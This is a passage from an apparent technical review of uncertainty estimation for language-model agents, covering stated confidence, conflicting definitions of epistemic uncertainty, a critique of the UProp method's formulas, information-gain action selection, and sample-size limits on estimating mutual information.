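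Separating the two numbers clearly helped, but the results are still poor. Because half the requests were vague, an agent that asked for clarification every time would have an F1 of 0.67. The new prompt only matches that on household tasks and falls well below it on shopping. Results also varied widely between models. On shopping, GLM-4.7 reached 0.76, while GPT-5.1 reached only 0.15 because it caught about a tenth of the vague requests. *Why Don't You Know?* likewise found that stated confidence detects vague questions better than other scores do, but only for some models.

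Of these signals, stated confidence is the furthest from mutual information, because it has no mathematical link to a distribution over answers or parameters. The model generates the number as text, and may have learned to write "0.9" for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on every benchmark, with average gaps between 0.24 and 0.66. It still sometimes ranked runs usefully. With the single-confidence prompt, GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step predicted success with an AUROC of 0.861 on ordinary shopping tasks, but 0.424, which is worse than guessing, on tasks that simulate 11 real websites.

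Asking for confidence might also distract the model from its task. The average success rate fell from 28.6% with the single-confidence prompt to 27.0% with the two-number prompt. Matsnev attributes the drop to the extra instructions, but with about 2,500 runs for each prompt, a difference this small could easily be chance.

A high AUROC for stated confidence can also be misleading when it covers a whole run. One common approach is to multiply the confidence values from all the steps, so that longer runs get lower scores. On the household tasks, this gave GPT-5.1 AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.96. Matsnev then replaced every confidence value with a random number between 0 and 1, and the AUROCs were between 0.92 and 0.94. Failed runs took more steps, so the product predicted failure even when the confidence values contained no information. (The paper's formula also takes a root to adjust for length,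 but random numbers could not have done so well if the experiment had applied it.)

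## The case for measuring uncertainty over an agent's whole run

An agent's chance of completing a task depends on how its mistakes are correlated, as well as on its chance of getting each step right. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it finishes 35% of its runs without a mistake. If it gets either every step right or every step wrong, that figure is 90%. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's mistakes are correlated, because later steps build on earlier ones. A score that is accurate for single steps can therefore be badly wrong for the whole run.

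Examining the model alone also misses uncertainty that comes from noisy tools, and an agent can reduce some of its uncertainty by searching or asking the user. Researchers who stress these points want to track uncertainty through the whole run, but they disagree about whether mutual information is the right measure.

### Definitions that conflict

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty stops making sense once an agent talks with a user. They begin by pointing out that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even for a single yes-or-no question. Take the earlier example of two plausible models that are certain of opposite answers. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between models, it is at its maximum here. Wimmer and colleagues instead require it to shrink as the set of plausible models shrinks, so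 with only two left it should be close to its minimum. A third school measures it by how much training data resembled the question, which the example doesn't specify.

The first two definitions can rank cases in opposite orders. Suppose that every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The average prediction is still 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the average entropy of the plausible models is 0.721 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.279 bits, but under Wimmer and colleagues' requirements this case has the greatest epistemic uncertainty. Both definitions are reasonable. If two models each predict a different answer with certainty, learning which one is right would settle the answer. Learning the exact probability of "yes" usually would not, even though there was more to learn.

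Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model could. Balabanov and Linander use the first definition.

Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), who estimated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with a wide range of methods, including the entropy decomposition applied to an ensemble of image classifiers. The rank correlations between the two estimates were between 0.8 and 0.999. The two estimates were about as good as each other at recognising unfamiliar inputs, which should be an epistemic task, and at predicting disagreement between human labellers, which should be an aleatoric one. This similarity is a practical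 problem for anyone who wants an agent to respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. The results do not show that the two kinds are the same, since difficult inputs may raise both, and the estimates may share errors.

Uncertainty can also switch between reducible and irreducible during a conversation. Uncertainty about a vague request becomes reducible once the agent can ask about it, as Matsnev's design assumed. Conversely, an agent that seems to lack a fact may search for it and find that the extra information does not resolve the matter. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that in such exchanges it becomes subjective which uncertainties are reducible. They would rather study how agents can recognise missing details in a request, ask follow-up questions to reduce them, and describe the remaining uncertainty in words instead of a number. They accept that the traditional split and numerical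 scores are still useful in some areas.

### Epistemic uncertainty as what an experiment can reduce

In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) start from similar difficulties but reach a different conclusion. They keep the word "epistemic" but apply it to any uncertainty that an available experiment would reduce. An experiment can be asking the user a question, searching for a document or changing the prompt, as well as adding training data.

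Let $\Xi$ be the unknown quantity of interest and $\Lambda$ the outcome of the experiment. The expected information gain is the average drop in the entropy of $\Xi$:

$$I(\Xi;\Lambda)=H(\Xi)-\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\big[H(\Xi\mid\Lambda=\lambda)\big].$$

This is the mutual information between the two. If $\Xi$ is the right parameters and $\Lambda$ is the true answer to a question, it is the epistemic term of the standard decomposition. If $\Xi$ is the model's answer and $\Lambda$ is a clarification, it is the term labeled aleatoric in input clarification ensembling. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to that label because aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, and the method is meant to reduce it by asking the user. Under their definition, the 0.531 bits in the earlier 90/10 and 10/90 example are epistemic in both cases, but each case involves a different experiment.

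Anyone who reports epistemic uncertainty must specify the experiment that could reduce it. A coin toss is aleatoric for someone who can only watch it, and partly epistemic for someone who can measure the coin's motion. Uncertainty that the available experiments cannot reduce is effectively aleatoric. This explains why the labels change during a conversation when the agent gains or uses up a way of finding something out. It does not resolve the dispute over two plausible models versus many, because it adopts the mutual-information side.

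The definition also shows where researchers' measurements don't match their aims. Zhang and Choi (2023) wanted to score how much a clarification would improve a model's answer, but they measured the total entropy of the answers across simulated clarifications, which includes uncertainty that no clarification would remove. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that the drop in entropy from clarification would have matched the aim.

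One limitation is that someone has to think of each source of uncertainty in advance and supply clarifications, documents or prompts to test it. Sources that nobody lists end up in the remainder. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the objection that Bayesian methods need probabilities for possibilities nobody has imagined. They reply that a language model can represent such possibilities as rare texts. This defence seems weak, because the probability a model assigns to a text may not be sensible.

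The larger problem is that the calculation uses the model's own answers, which may not be coherent. The model's prediction without a clarification may differ from the average of its predictions with each clarification, and the measured drop in entropy can then be negative. The model may also become more certain for bad reasons, since a false document can make its answers just as certain as a true one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge of a person or place is shaky if contexts strongly affect its answers about that subject, but a model that copies from its prompt will be sensitive to documents even on subjects it knows well.

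### Letting uncertainty fall during a run

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give a general formula for a run's uncertainty. Their $O_0$ is the user's original request, $A_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, and $O_t$ is the observation that follows. The state $E_t$ contains the history so far and the contents of any database the agent is working on, and $E_0$ specifies the task. If $U$ is entropy, or another measure that obeys the chain rule, the total is

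$$U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[U(A_t\mid E_{t-1},O_{t-1})+U(O_t\mid A_t,E_t)\Big].$$

The first term is uncertainty about the task and the request. Each step then adds the agent's uncertainty about what to do and the unpredictability of the observation that follows. A question answered in one step is the special case with one action and no further observation. Most existing scores cover only the uncertainty of the answer and leave out the ambiguity of the request.

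Oh and colleagues tested simple scores on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. They ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 once on each of 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, averaged each score over the run, and measured how well the average predicted failure. The table gives the AUROCs. Surprisal is the average negative log-probability of the agent's tokens.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Surprisal | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
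|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Most of these scores are only slightly better than guessing, and the last row is based on about four failures. In the telecom conversations, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so an agent can evidently grow more confident while heading for failure. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that high uncertainty at a step is also hard to interpret, because the agent may either not know the right action or have several good ones to choose from.

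The observation terms are hard to measure as well. Oh and colleagues used the agent's own model to estimate the probability of each user message, and the values differed markedly from those of the model that had played the user. A separate model instructed to predict the next observation gave closer values in many cases.

The formula has a further drawback. No term in it is negative, so the total can never fall as the run continues, even when a reply from the user settles the most important question. Oh and colleagues therefore propose a different rule for actions that gather information and are consistent with the known facts. Such a step contributes

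$$-I\big(O_t;O_0\mid E_t\setminus O_0\big),$$

which is minus the conditional mutual information between the new observation and the original request, given the rest of the history. All other steps still add the uncertainty of the action and the observation. A classifier, possibly another language model, decides which rule applies. Searching a flight database or asking for a booking number would count as gathering information, whereas silent planning or cancelling a reservation would not.

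Subtracting what the agent learns is sensible, but the choice of variables is doubtful. Suppose two users both write "Book me a flight to London", and one means London in England while the other means London in Ontario. The agent asks which city they want. The reply removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the destination, but both users wrote the same request, so the mutual information between the reply and the request is zero. The agent needs information about the user's goal, which the request expresses only partly. The rule also leaves out the agent's uncertainty about which action to take whenever it chooses to search or ask, however arbitrary that choice was.

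Oh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating mutual information is "notorious for its difficulty". They suggest using neural estimators, which are networks that learn to estimate it from samples, or asking a language model for the value, though they say the second method lacks a solid theoretical basis. Neural estimators normally need many pairs of requests and observations, but an agent mid-task has one request and one new observation. An early version of the paper, from February 2026, focused on this proposal. After feedback, Oh and colleagues moved it to an appendix, and their experiments test existing scores instead.

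### UProp and inherited uncertainty

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, do provide and test an estimator. They want to know how much of the uncertainty at one step comes from earlier decisions. They assume that the environment always responds to the same decisions in the same way, so that the only randomness is in the agent's decisions $y_1,\dots,y_t$. The entropy of a decision then splits as follows:

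$$H(y_t)=\underbrace{H(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})}_{\text{intrinsic}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}I(y_t;y_i\mid y_{i+1:t-1})}_{\text{extrinsic}}.$$

The intrinsic part is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's earlier decisions are known. By the chain rule, the extrinsic part equals the mutual information between the current decision and all the earlier ones together.

Suppose an agent looks in one of two directories with equal probability, then runs one of two commands. It picks the first command with probability 0.9 after the first directory and 0.1 after the second. Before the run starts, the two commands are equally likely, so the entropy of the command is 1 bit, of which 0.469 bits are intrinsic and 0.531 bits are extrinsic. The numbers are the same as in the example with two versions of a model, but here the agent's earlier decisions take the place of the model's parameters.

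Duan and colleagues describe the extrinsic part as knowledge uncertainty, Malinin and Gales's term for epistemic uncertainty, but the substitution makes that reading unreliable. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise either of two equally good reports, and the agent picks one at random and opens it. The choice and the next action share 1 bit of mutual information, although the agent lacks no relevant knowledge. Any sensible plan creates such dependence between steps. The opposite error is also possible, because a mistaken decision that the agent makes in every run adds no extrinsic uncertainty.

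### Why exact calculation branches

Calculating the mutual information between two distant steps exactly requires averaging over everything the agent might do in between. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are $10^{10}$ possible paths, and each may produce different responses from the environment. Duan and colleagues conclude that even sampling becomes infeasible, because estimating how one step depends on another requires sampling later decisions for many earlier ones.

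That conclusion is too strong for the total extrinsic part. One could sample ten complete runs and score each run's decision at a given step under the histories of the other nine, much as the ensemble calculation scores each answer under every member. For ten-step runs, this takes 810 extra scoring passes and no further actions in the environment. The amount of computation is high but not exponential. The estimate could not exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, and it would require a model that can score a given text.

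UProp uses a different shortcut:

1. Sample ten possible decisions for the current step.
2. Choose one of them at random and carry it out.
3. Add the result to the history and repeat until the agent gives a final answer.
4. Run the whole procedure ten times.

A ten-step task then takes 1,000 sampled decisions, of which the agent carries out 100. The nine unused decisions at each step show what else the agent might have done, but not what would have happened next.

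### What the printed formula measures

Pointwise mutual information normally compares the probabilities of two particular values, by taking the logarithm of $p(y_t\mid y_{t-1})/p(y_t)$. UProp's version fixes only the earlier decision and averages over the later one:

$$\mathrm{PMI}=\sum_{y_t}p(y_t\mid y_{t-1})\ln\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{t-1})}{p(y_t)}.$$

The sampled decisions provide the numerator. The denominator is the probability of $y_t$ averaged over all the earlier decisions that the agent might have taken, and most of these were never carried out. UProp approximates it by giving each unused decision a weight that depends on its distance $d_n$ from the one that the agent carried out. With ten samples, the weight is

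$$K(d_n)=\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d_n^2/2}\Big)^{10}.$$

The difficulty is that the approximation uses the same next-step probability for every alternative:

$$\hat p(y_t)=\sum_{n=1}^{10}p(y_t\mid y_{t-1})\,K(d_n)=p(y_t\mid y_{t-1})\sum_{n=1}^{10}K(d_n).$$

When this goes into the ratio, $p(y_t\mid y_{t-1})$ cancels, which leaves

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PMI}}=-\ln\sum_{n=1}^{10}K(d_n).$$

The formula no longer includes the current decision, so the result depends only on how varied the sampled decisions were at the earlier step, whether or not the choice between them mattered later. If two differently worded searches lead to the same page and the same next action, the true mutual information is zero, but the estimate is the same as if they had led to different pages and different actions.

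Duan and colleagues justify the approximation by assuming that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. That is reasonable for nearly identical decisions. But if the next step is the same after every alternative, it does not depend on the earlier decision, so the approximation removes the dependence it is supposed to measure.

The constants in the formula are also wrong. If all ten earlier decisions are identical, every distance is zero and each weight is $(1/\sqrt{2\pi})^{10}$, so the estimate is

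$$10\ln\sqrt{2\pi}-\ln 10=9.19-2.30=6.89\text{ nats}.$$

The result should be zero, since Duan and colleagues write that an earlier step with only one possible decision adds no uncertainty. The proof in the appendix also fails to divide by the number of samples or rescale the weights. With 100 identical samples, the estimate would be about 87 nats, although Duan and colleagues claim in the proof that it converges as the number of samples grows. Dividing the sum by ten and giving identical decisions a weight of 1 would bring the result to zero. This would correct the constant, but the estimate would still leave out the current decision.

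UProp measures distance by comparing the spelling of short actions, which is fast but crude. The commands "chmod 644" and "chmod 744" differ by one character but set different permissions, and two commands with different spellings may do the same thing.

UProp also counts some uncertainty more than once when it adds up the steps. By the chain rule, the entropy of a complete run is the sum of its intrinsic parts, but UProp adds the extrinsic parts too. Suppose an agent chooses randomly between two equally likely plans and then follows the chosen plan without further randomness for nine steps. The run has an entropy of 1 bit, but UProp's total is 10 bits because it counts the same choice again at every later step. The paper's proof that the total converges to the entropy of the run holds only if the steps are independent, in which case there is no extrinsic uncertainty to propagate.

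Longer runs would get much higher totals, so UProp divides by a correction for length. Let $u_t$ be the intrinsic part at step $t$ and $e_t$ the extrinsic part. The score for one run is

$$\frac{\sum_t(u_t+e_t)}{\sum_t(1+e_t/u_t)}=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,u_t}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=1+\frac{e_t}{u_t}.$$

The two sides are equal because $u_t+e_t=u_t(1+e_t/u_t)$. The final score is therefore a weighted average of the intrinsic uncertainties, and the extrinsic uncertainties affect only the weights. If every step has an intrinsic uncertainty of 1 nat, the score is 1 nat however much extrinsic uncertainty the steps inherit.

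The weights can also produce odd results. Suppose a run has an intrinsic uncertainty of 2 nats at the first step and 0.01 nats at the second, and the second step inherits 7 nats. The plain average of the intrinsic values is about 1 nat, but the UProp score is 0.013, because the second step gets almost all the weight. One nearly certain step can make the whole run look certain. If the code follows the published formula, which it may not, UProp is an unusually weighted average of ordinary step entropies, not an estimate of mutual information.

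### UProp's results

A score can be useful even if its derivation is wrong. Duan and colleagues tested UProp on 144 tasks from AgentBench-OS, in which an agent works in a Linux system, and on 200 questions from StrategyQA, which require searching Wikipedia for several facts. On average, the best of the seven baselines was the entropy of the sampled decisions, averaged over the steps. The table compares its AUROCs with UProp's.

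| Model | AgentBench-OS, entropy | AgentBench-OS, UProp | StrategyQA, entropy | StrategyQA, UProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.542 | 0.544 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.623 | 0.604 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.760 | 0.814 | 0.669 | 0.766 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.724 | 0.767 | 0.559 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.573 | 0.617 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.628 |

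UProp scored higher on average, but it scored lower with Qwen on AgentBench-OS and with GPT-3.5-Turbo on StrategyQA. Combining the step entropies by root mean square instead gave 0.551 for GPT-4.1-Nano on StrategyQA, which is also higher than UProp. Without Gemma, UProp's average lead shrinks from 0.023 to 0.016 on AgentBench-OS and from 0.035 to 0.019 on StrategyQA. With 144 tasks, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing two scores on the same tasks is more precise, but the differences for individual models are still mostly too small to rely on.

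The entropy baseline scored 0.748 on AgentBench-OS, which is also evidence against the broader claim that scores designed for single answers do not work for agents. Such scores did badly in the customer-service conversations and much better on this benchmark. The comparison is loose, because this baseline used ten runs per task, whereas Oh and colleagues used the token probabilities of one run.

Duan and colleagues tested the contribution of each part of UProp by removing one at a time on AgentBench-OS. Removing the extrinsic part lowered AUROC by 4.4 to 6.7 points, and removing the intrinsic part lowered it by 1.1 to 7.4. The average AUROC was 0.718 without the extrinsic part and 0.740 without the intrinsic part. Both averages are below the entropy baseline, although the version without the extrinsic part should be nearly the same as that baseline. The difference may arise because UProp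 by default counts only the sampled runs that end in the same answer as the agent's main response. The ablation shows that the two parts work better together within UProp, but the gain over ordinary entropy is about half as large as the ablation suggests.

Duan and colleagues also report that intrinsic uncertainty contributes most in the first few steps and extrinsic uncertainty dominates later. The printed formula would produce this pattern by itself. Each earlier decision adds at least 6.89 nats, so the fifth step would have at least 27.5 nats of extrinsic uncertainty even if the agent had made the same decisions in every sample.

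### Choosing the next action by expected information gain

Mutual information can also help an agent decide what to do next. Before acting, the agent estimates how much each available question or search would reduce its uncertainty about something it needs to know, and picks the most informative one. If $G$ is the thing it needs to know and $O_a$ is the observation after action $a$, the expected information gain can also be written as

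$$I(G;O_a)=H(O_a)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(O_a\mid G)\big].$$

This form shows why an unpredictable result is not always worth having. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of four files, and the agent can run one of the following checks:

| Check | Entropy of the result (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable test of two files together | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable test of one file | 0.811 | 0.811 |
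| Test of two files that is wrong 10% of the time | 1 | 0.531 |
| Coin flip | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the location of the fault determines the result, so the expected gain equals the entropy of the result. In the other two rows, some or all of the entropy is noise. An agent that picked the check with the least predictable result would have no reason to prefer a good test to a coin flip.

*BED-LLM* (2025) applies this method, Bayesian experimental design, to conversations in which a language model gathers information over several turns. It starts with a distribution over hypotheses and models the likely answers under each one. As the conversation continues, it filters out hypotheses inconsistent with the history. It avoids the common assumption that a hypothesis fully determines the answer. Under that assumption, the expected gain would reduce to the entropy of the answer, as in the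 first two rows of the table. *BED-LLM* reports substantial improvements over earlier approaches. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a similar method by Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), which chooses the clarifying question with the highest expected gain.

An estimate used to choose a question can be less accurate than one used to warn about a wrong answer. The agent only needs to rank its options, so it still picks the right question if every estimate is too low by the same amount. It also does not need to classify the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic, because the uncertainty concerns a stated unknown, such as the user's destination.

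However, the agent has to predict the possible results of an action before taking it, such as a user's replies to a question or the contents of the pages a search might return. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that reliable simulators are not always available. On τ²-bench, the agent's predictions matched the simulated users' messages poorly, which suggests that even ordinary replies can be difficult to predict. If the right answer is not among the replies it predicts, the agent may underestimate the value of asking.

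Expected information gain gives every bit equal weight, whatever depends on it. Asking about a seat preference may remove more entropy than asking whether to cancel a booking, although a mistake about the cancellation would be far more serious. The agent therefore has to choose $G$ carefully, or weigh the information against the consequences of acting without it.

Choosing one action at a time can also miss information that is useful only in combination. Suppose an agent needs to find out whether two settings match, and each is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the other. Reading either setting alone gives 0 bits about the answer, but reading both gives 1 bit. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore see no reason to read either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write that the gains from independent sources add up, but here the separate gains total 0 bits rather than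 1.

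## How many samples a usable estimate needs

The estimators described so far use anything from two noisy copies of a model to a thousand sampled decisions per task. Whether that is enough depends on how much mutual information there is to measure. For long texts and trajectories, a theorem rules out strong guarantees with any realistic number of samples. For short answers with a few possible meanings, the theorem hardly matters, but small samples make models appear to disagree when they don't.

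### A limit on guarantees

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider an estimator that takes $N$ samples of a pair of quantities and returns a lower bound on their mutual information. They require the bound to be correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. They prove that, for $N\ge 50$, such a bound will be at most

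$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

at least 96% of the time, even if the true value is far larger. The limit is 12.8 nats for 50 samples and 32.6 nats for a million. A guarantee of 100 nats would take at least $4\times10^{20}$ samples.

The proof starts from the fact that the mutual information between two discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one. A guaranteed lower bound on the mutual information is therefore also a guaranteed lower bound on each entropy.

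If 100 samples are all different, they cannot justify a guarantee that the distribution's entropy is above 13.4 nats. A distribution with 680,000 equally likely outcomes has an entropy of $\ln 680{,}000=13.4$ nats, and 100 samples from it would all be different more than 99% of the time. The true distribution might have infinitely many outcomes and a far larger entropy, but we could not reliably tell this from the samples.

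McAllester and Stratos apply the same idea to any distribution. They keep its most probable outcomes and replace the rest with a limited number of equally likely outcomes that have the same total probability. A sample of size $N$ will rarely contain any of the rare outcomes twice, so it looks the same under both distributions. The guarantee must therefore also hold for the new distribution, which has at most $2kN^2$ outcomes and so an entropy of at most $2\ln N+\ln 2k$, where the constant $k$ depends on the required confidence.

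### Neural estimators

The limit also applies to neural estimators, which Oh and colleagues suggested for agents. The best known is MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator), which Belghazi and colleagues proposed in 2018. It uses the fact that, for any bounded function $f$,

$$I(X;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[f(x,y)]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big].$$

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs whose members are drawn independently. MINE trains a neural network $f$ to maximize the right-hand side on a sample.

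The second average is hard to estimate because rare outcomes can dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose $f$ is 20 for one independent pair in 10,000 and 0 for the rest. The true second term is 10.8 nats, but a sample of 128 pairs will miss the rare case 98.7% of the time and give an estimate of zero, which makes the estimated mutual information 10.8 nats too high. A bound that allows for such unseen cases cannot exceed about $\ln N$.

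Belghazi and colleagues claimed that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality and found that, with the error corrected, the number grows exponentially.

They also tested MINE on artificial data with known mutual information, using 128 samples at each of 3,000 training steps. The table gives the true and estimated values in nats. Contrastive predictive coding trains a network to pick out the true partner of a sample from a set of candidates.

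| True value | MINE | Contrastive predictive coding | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These are best cases, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each method to get as close as possible to the true value. Contrastive predictive coding cannot exceed $\ln 128=4.85$, much as an ensemble estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members. MINE can exceed 4.85 but was unstable when it did.

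The last column is their own proposal. It fits one model to $X$ alone and another to $X$ given $Y$, and subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. Apart from sampling error, each loss overestimates an entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low. The theorem does not apply to this method because the method does not guarantee a bound. It did well here partly because the fitted models had the right form, though it was about as accurate when the form was somewhat wrong. On pairs of related news articles, it estimated 120 bits of mutual information. On randomly shuffled pairs, where the true value should be close to zero, it gave −2.4 bits.

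### Where the limit applies

A guarantee for the 120 bits of mutual information between two news articles would take about $10^{17}$ pairs, and agent trajectories can contain much more text than an article. In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) name video and reinforcement learning as settings where mutual information is too large for this kind of bound. They point out that successive video frames share more information when the scene contains more objects.

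The same is true of an agent's observations and actions. If an agent copies a random ten-digit order number from a web page into its next command, the page and the command share at least 23 nats. The theorem requires at least 8,000 samples to guarantee 23 nats, and about 80 trillion if the agent copies three such numbers.

However, the theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. Someone who knows that an agent copies order numbers can calculate the 23 nats without any samples. An estimate without a guarantee may also be good enough to rank actions or flag doubtful answers.

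The theorem is also irrelevant to most of the short-answer experiments described earlier. With five versions of a model, the mutual information is at most $\ln 5=1.61$ nats, far below the 12.8 nats that the theorem allows for 50 samples. McAllester and Stratos note that efficient estimators exist for distributions with few possible outcomes.

### How counting answers creates false disagreement

Suppose five identical models each answer a question ten times. Their answers will differ by chance, so one model might answer "head" seven times and another four times. Treating these frequencies as the models' true probabilities makes the models appear to disagree, although the true mutual information is zero.

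The size of this bias follows from the bias in an estimated entropy. Let $p$ be one model's true distribution over $S$ meanings, and let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies in $N$ generations. Because $\hat p$ equals $p$ on average, the plug-in entropy falls short by an average KL divergence:

$$H(p)-\mathbb{E}[H(\hat p)]=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\big]\approx\sum_s\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\hat p_s-p_s)^2]}{2p_s}=\sum_s\frac{1-p_s}{2N}=\frac{S-1}{2N}.$$

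The approximation is the first term of a series expansion, and the next step uses the variance of a frequency, $p_s(1-p_s)/N$.

Mutual information is the entropy of all the answers together minus the average entropy of each member's answers. With $M$ identical members, the combined sample has $MN$ answers, so its entropy is too low by only $(S-1)/(2MN)$. The average member's entropy is too low by $(S-1)/(2N)$. Subtracting a quantity that is too low makes the result too high, and the net bias is

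$$\frac{S-1}{2N}-\frac{S-1}{2MN}=\frac{(S-1)(M-1)}{2MN}\ \text{nats}.$$

With five meanings, five members and ten generations from each member, the formula gives $4\times4/100=0.16$ nats, or 0.23 bits. Reducing this tenfold takes 100 generations from each member, or 500 in total instead of 50. The same formula applies if the members are different prompts for one model.

The bias can be larger than the mutual information itself. In the earlier example of two models that predict 60/40 and 40/60, the true mutual information is 0.029 bits, but the bias with ten generations from each model is about 0.036 bits.

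The bias can affect AUROC because it differs between questions, growing with the number of possible meanings. With five members and ten generations each, it is 0.04 nats for a question with two meanings and 0.32 nats for one with nine. A request for a prime number would therefore get a high epistemic score even if all the members were identical. The estimate will also tend to rise and fall with ordinary entropy, so it may predict errors for reasons unrelated to disagreement between the members.

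Subtracting the expected bias would still leave random variation. When the true value is zero, $2MN$ times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(S-1)(M-1)$ degrees of freedom, a standard result in statistics. In the example with 50 answers, the standard deviation is then 0.06 nats, and about one question in 20 would get an estimate above 0.26 nats. With 30 generations from each member, 150 in total, the bias falls to 0.05 nats and the standard deviation to 0.02, which would be enough to detect a disagreement of 0.1 nats. An agent would need a similar number of samples at every step. With 100 samples per step instead of ten, UProp would need 10,000 sampled decisions for a ten-step task.

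### When the approximation fails

The formula assumes that each meaning is likely to appear several times in each member's sample. An exact calculation for the same 50 answers gives a bias of 0.19 nats if the five meanings are equally likely. If one meaning has a probability of 96% and the others 1% each, the bias is only 0.06 nats, because most samples contain none of the rare meanings.

The formula fails when there are more possible meanings than generations. For 1,000 meanings, it gives 40 nats, although an estimate from five members cannot exceed $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. With so many meanings, nearly all 50 answers differ, so each member's plug-in entropy is close to $\ln 10$, the combined entropy is close to $\ln 50$, and the difference is close to the maximum of $\ln 5$. The estimate therefore cannot distinguish five identical models that are guessing widely from five models that are certain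 of different answers. The same problem arose in the example of 100 unrelated answers to ten clarifications, in the discussion of Walha and colleagues' method.

Scoring passes avoid this bias because they give each member's exact probability for a text, but that probability covers only one wording. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible wordings, most of which never appear in the sample, so estimates over meanings usually rely on counting or something close to it.

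### An average inside a logarithm

Even with exact probabilities, the average prediction $\bar p(y)$ is an estimate, because a few members stand in for all the plausible versions of the model. The formula for mutual information then has one average inside another:

$$I(Y;\Theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\Big[\ln p_\theta(y)-\ln \mathbb{E}_{\theta'}[p_{\theta'}(y)]\Big].$$

Estimating both averages by sampling is called nested Monte Carlo. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that such estimates are generally biased when the outer average is taken over a nonlinear function of the inner one, such as its logarithm.

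If half the plausible models give an answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the true average is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. Estimating that logarithm from one randomly chosen model gives $\ln 0.9$ or $\ln 0.1$, which average −1.20. With two models the average estimate is −0.95, and with ten it is −0.73. These averages are all below −0.69, so the mutual information estimate is too high on average.

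That holds when the inner average excludes the model that wrote the answer. The ensemble formula described earlier includes the writer, which makes the estimate too low on average instead. Suppose the plausible models are evenly split between those that predict 90/10 and those that predict 10/90, so the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. In an ensemble of two randomly chosen models, both members make the same prediction half the time, and the ensemble formula gives 0.27 bits on average. Comparing each writer only with the other member gives an average of 1.27 bits. A researcher who computes both versions can tell from the gap between them whether the ensemble has enough members.

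More generations from the same two members would not close the gap. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018), which restates these results, notes that the error has a minimum above zero if either sample size stays fixed. Some error therefore remains with an ensemble of five, however many answers it generates.

The error also falls more slowly than in ordinary sampling. The mean squared error of an ordinary average is proportional to $1/T$, where $T$ is the total number of samples. Rainforth and colleagues derive a best rate of $1/T^{2/3}$ for one average nested inside another, with a smooth function applied to the inner one. Reaching this rate requires the number of outer samples to grow as the square of the number of inner samples. With $D$ levels of nesting, the best rate is $1/T^{2/(D+2)}$. The table shows how many times more samples it takes to make the typical error ten times smaller.

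| Calculation | Increase in total samples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 100 times |
| One nested average | 1,000 times |
| Two levels of nesting | 10,000 times |

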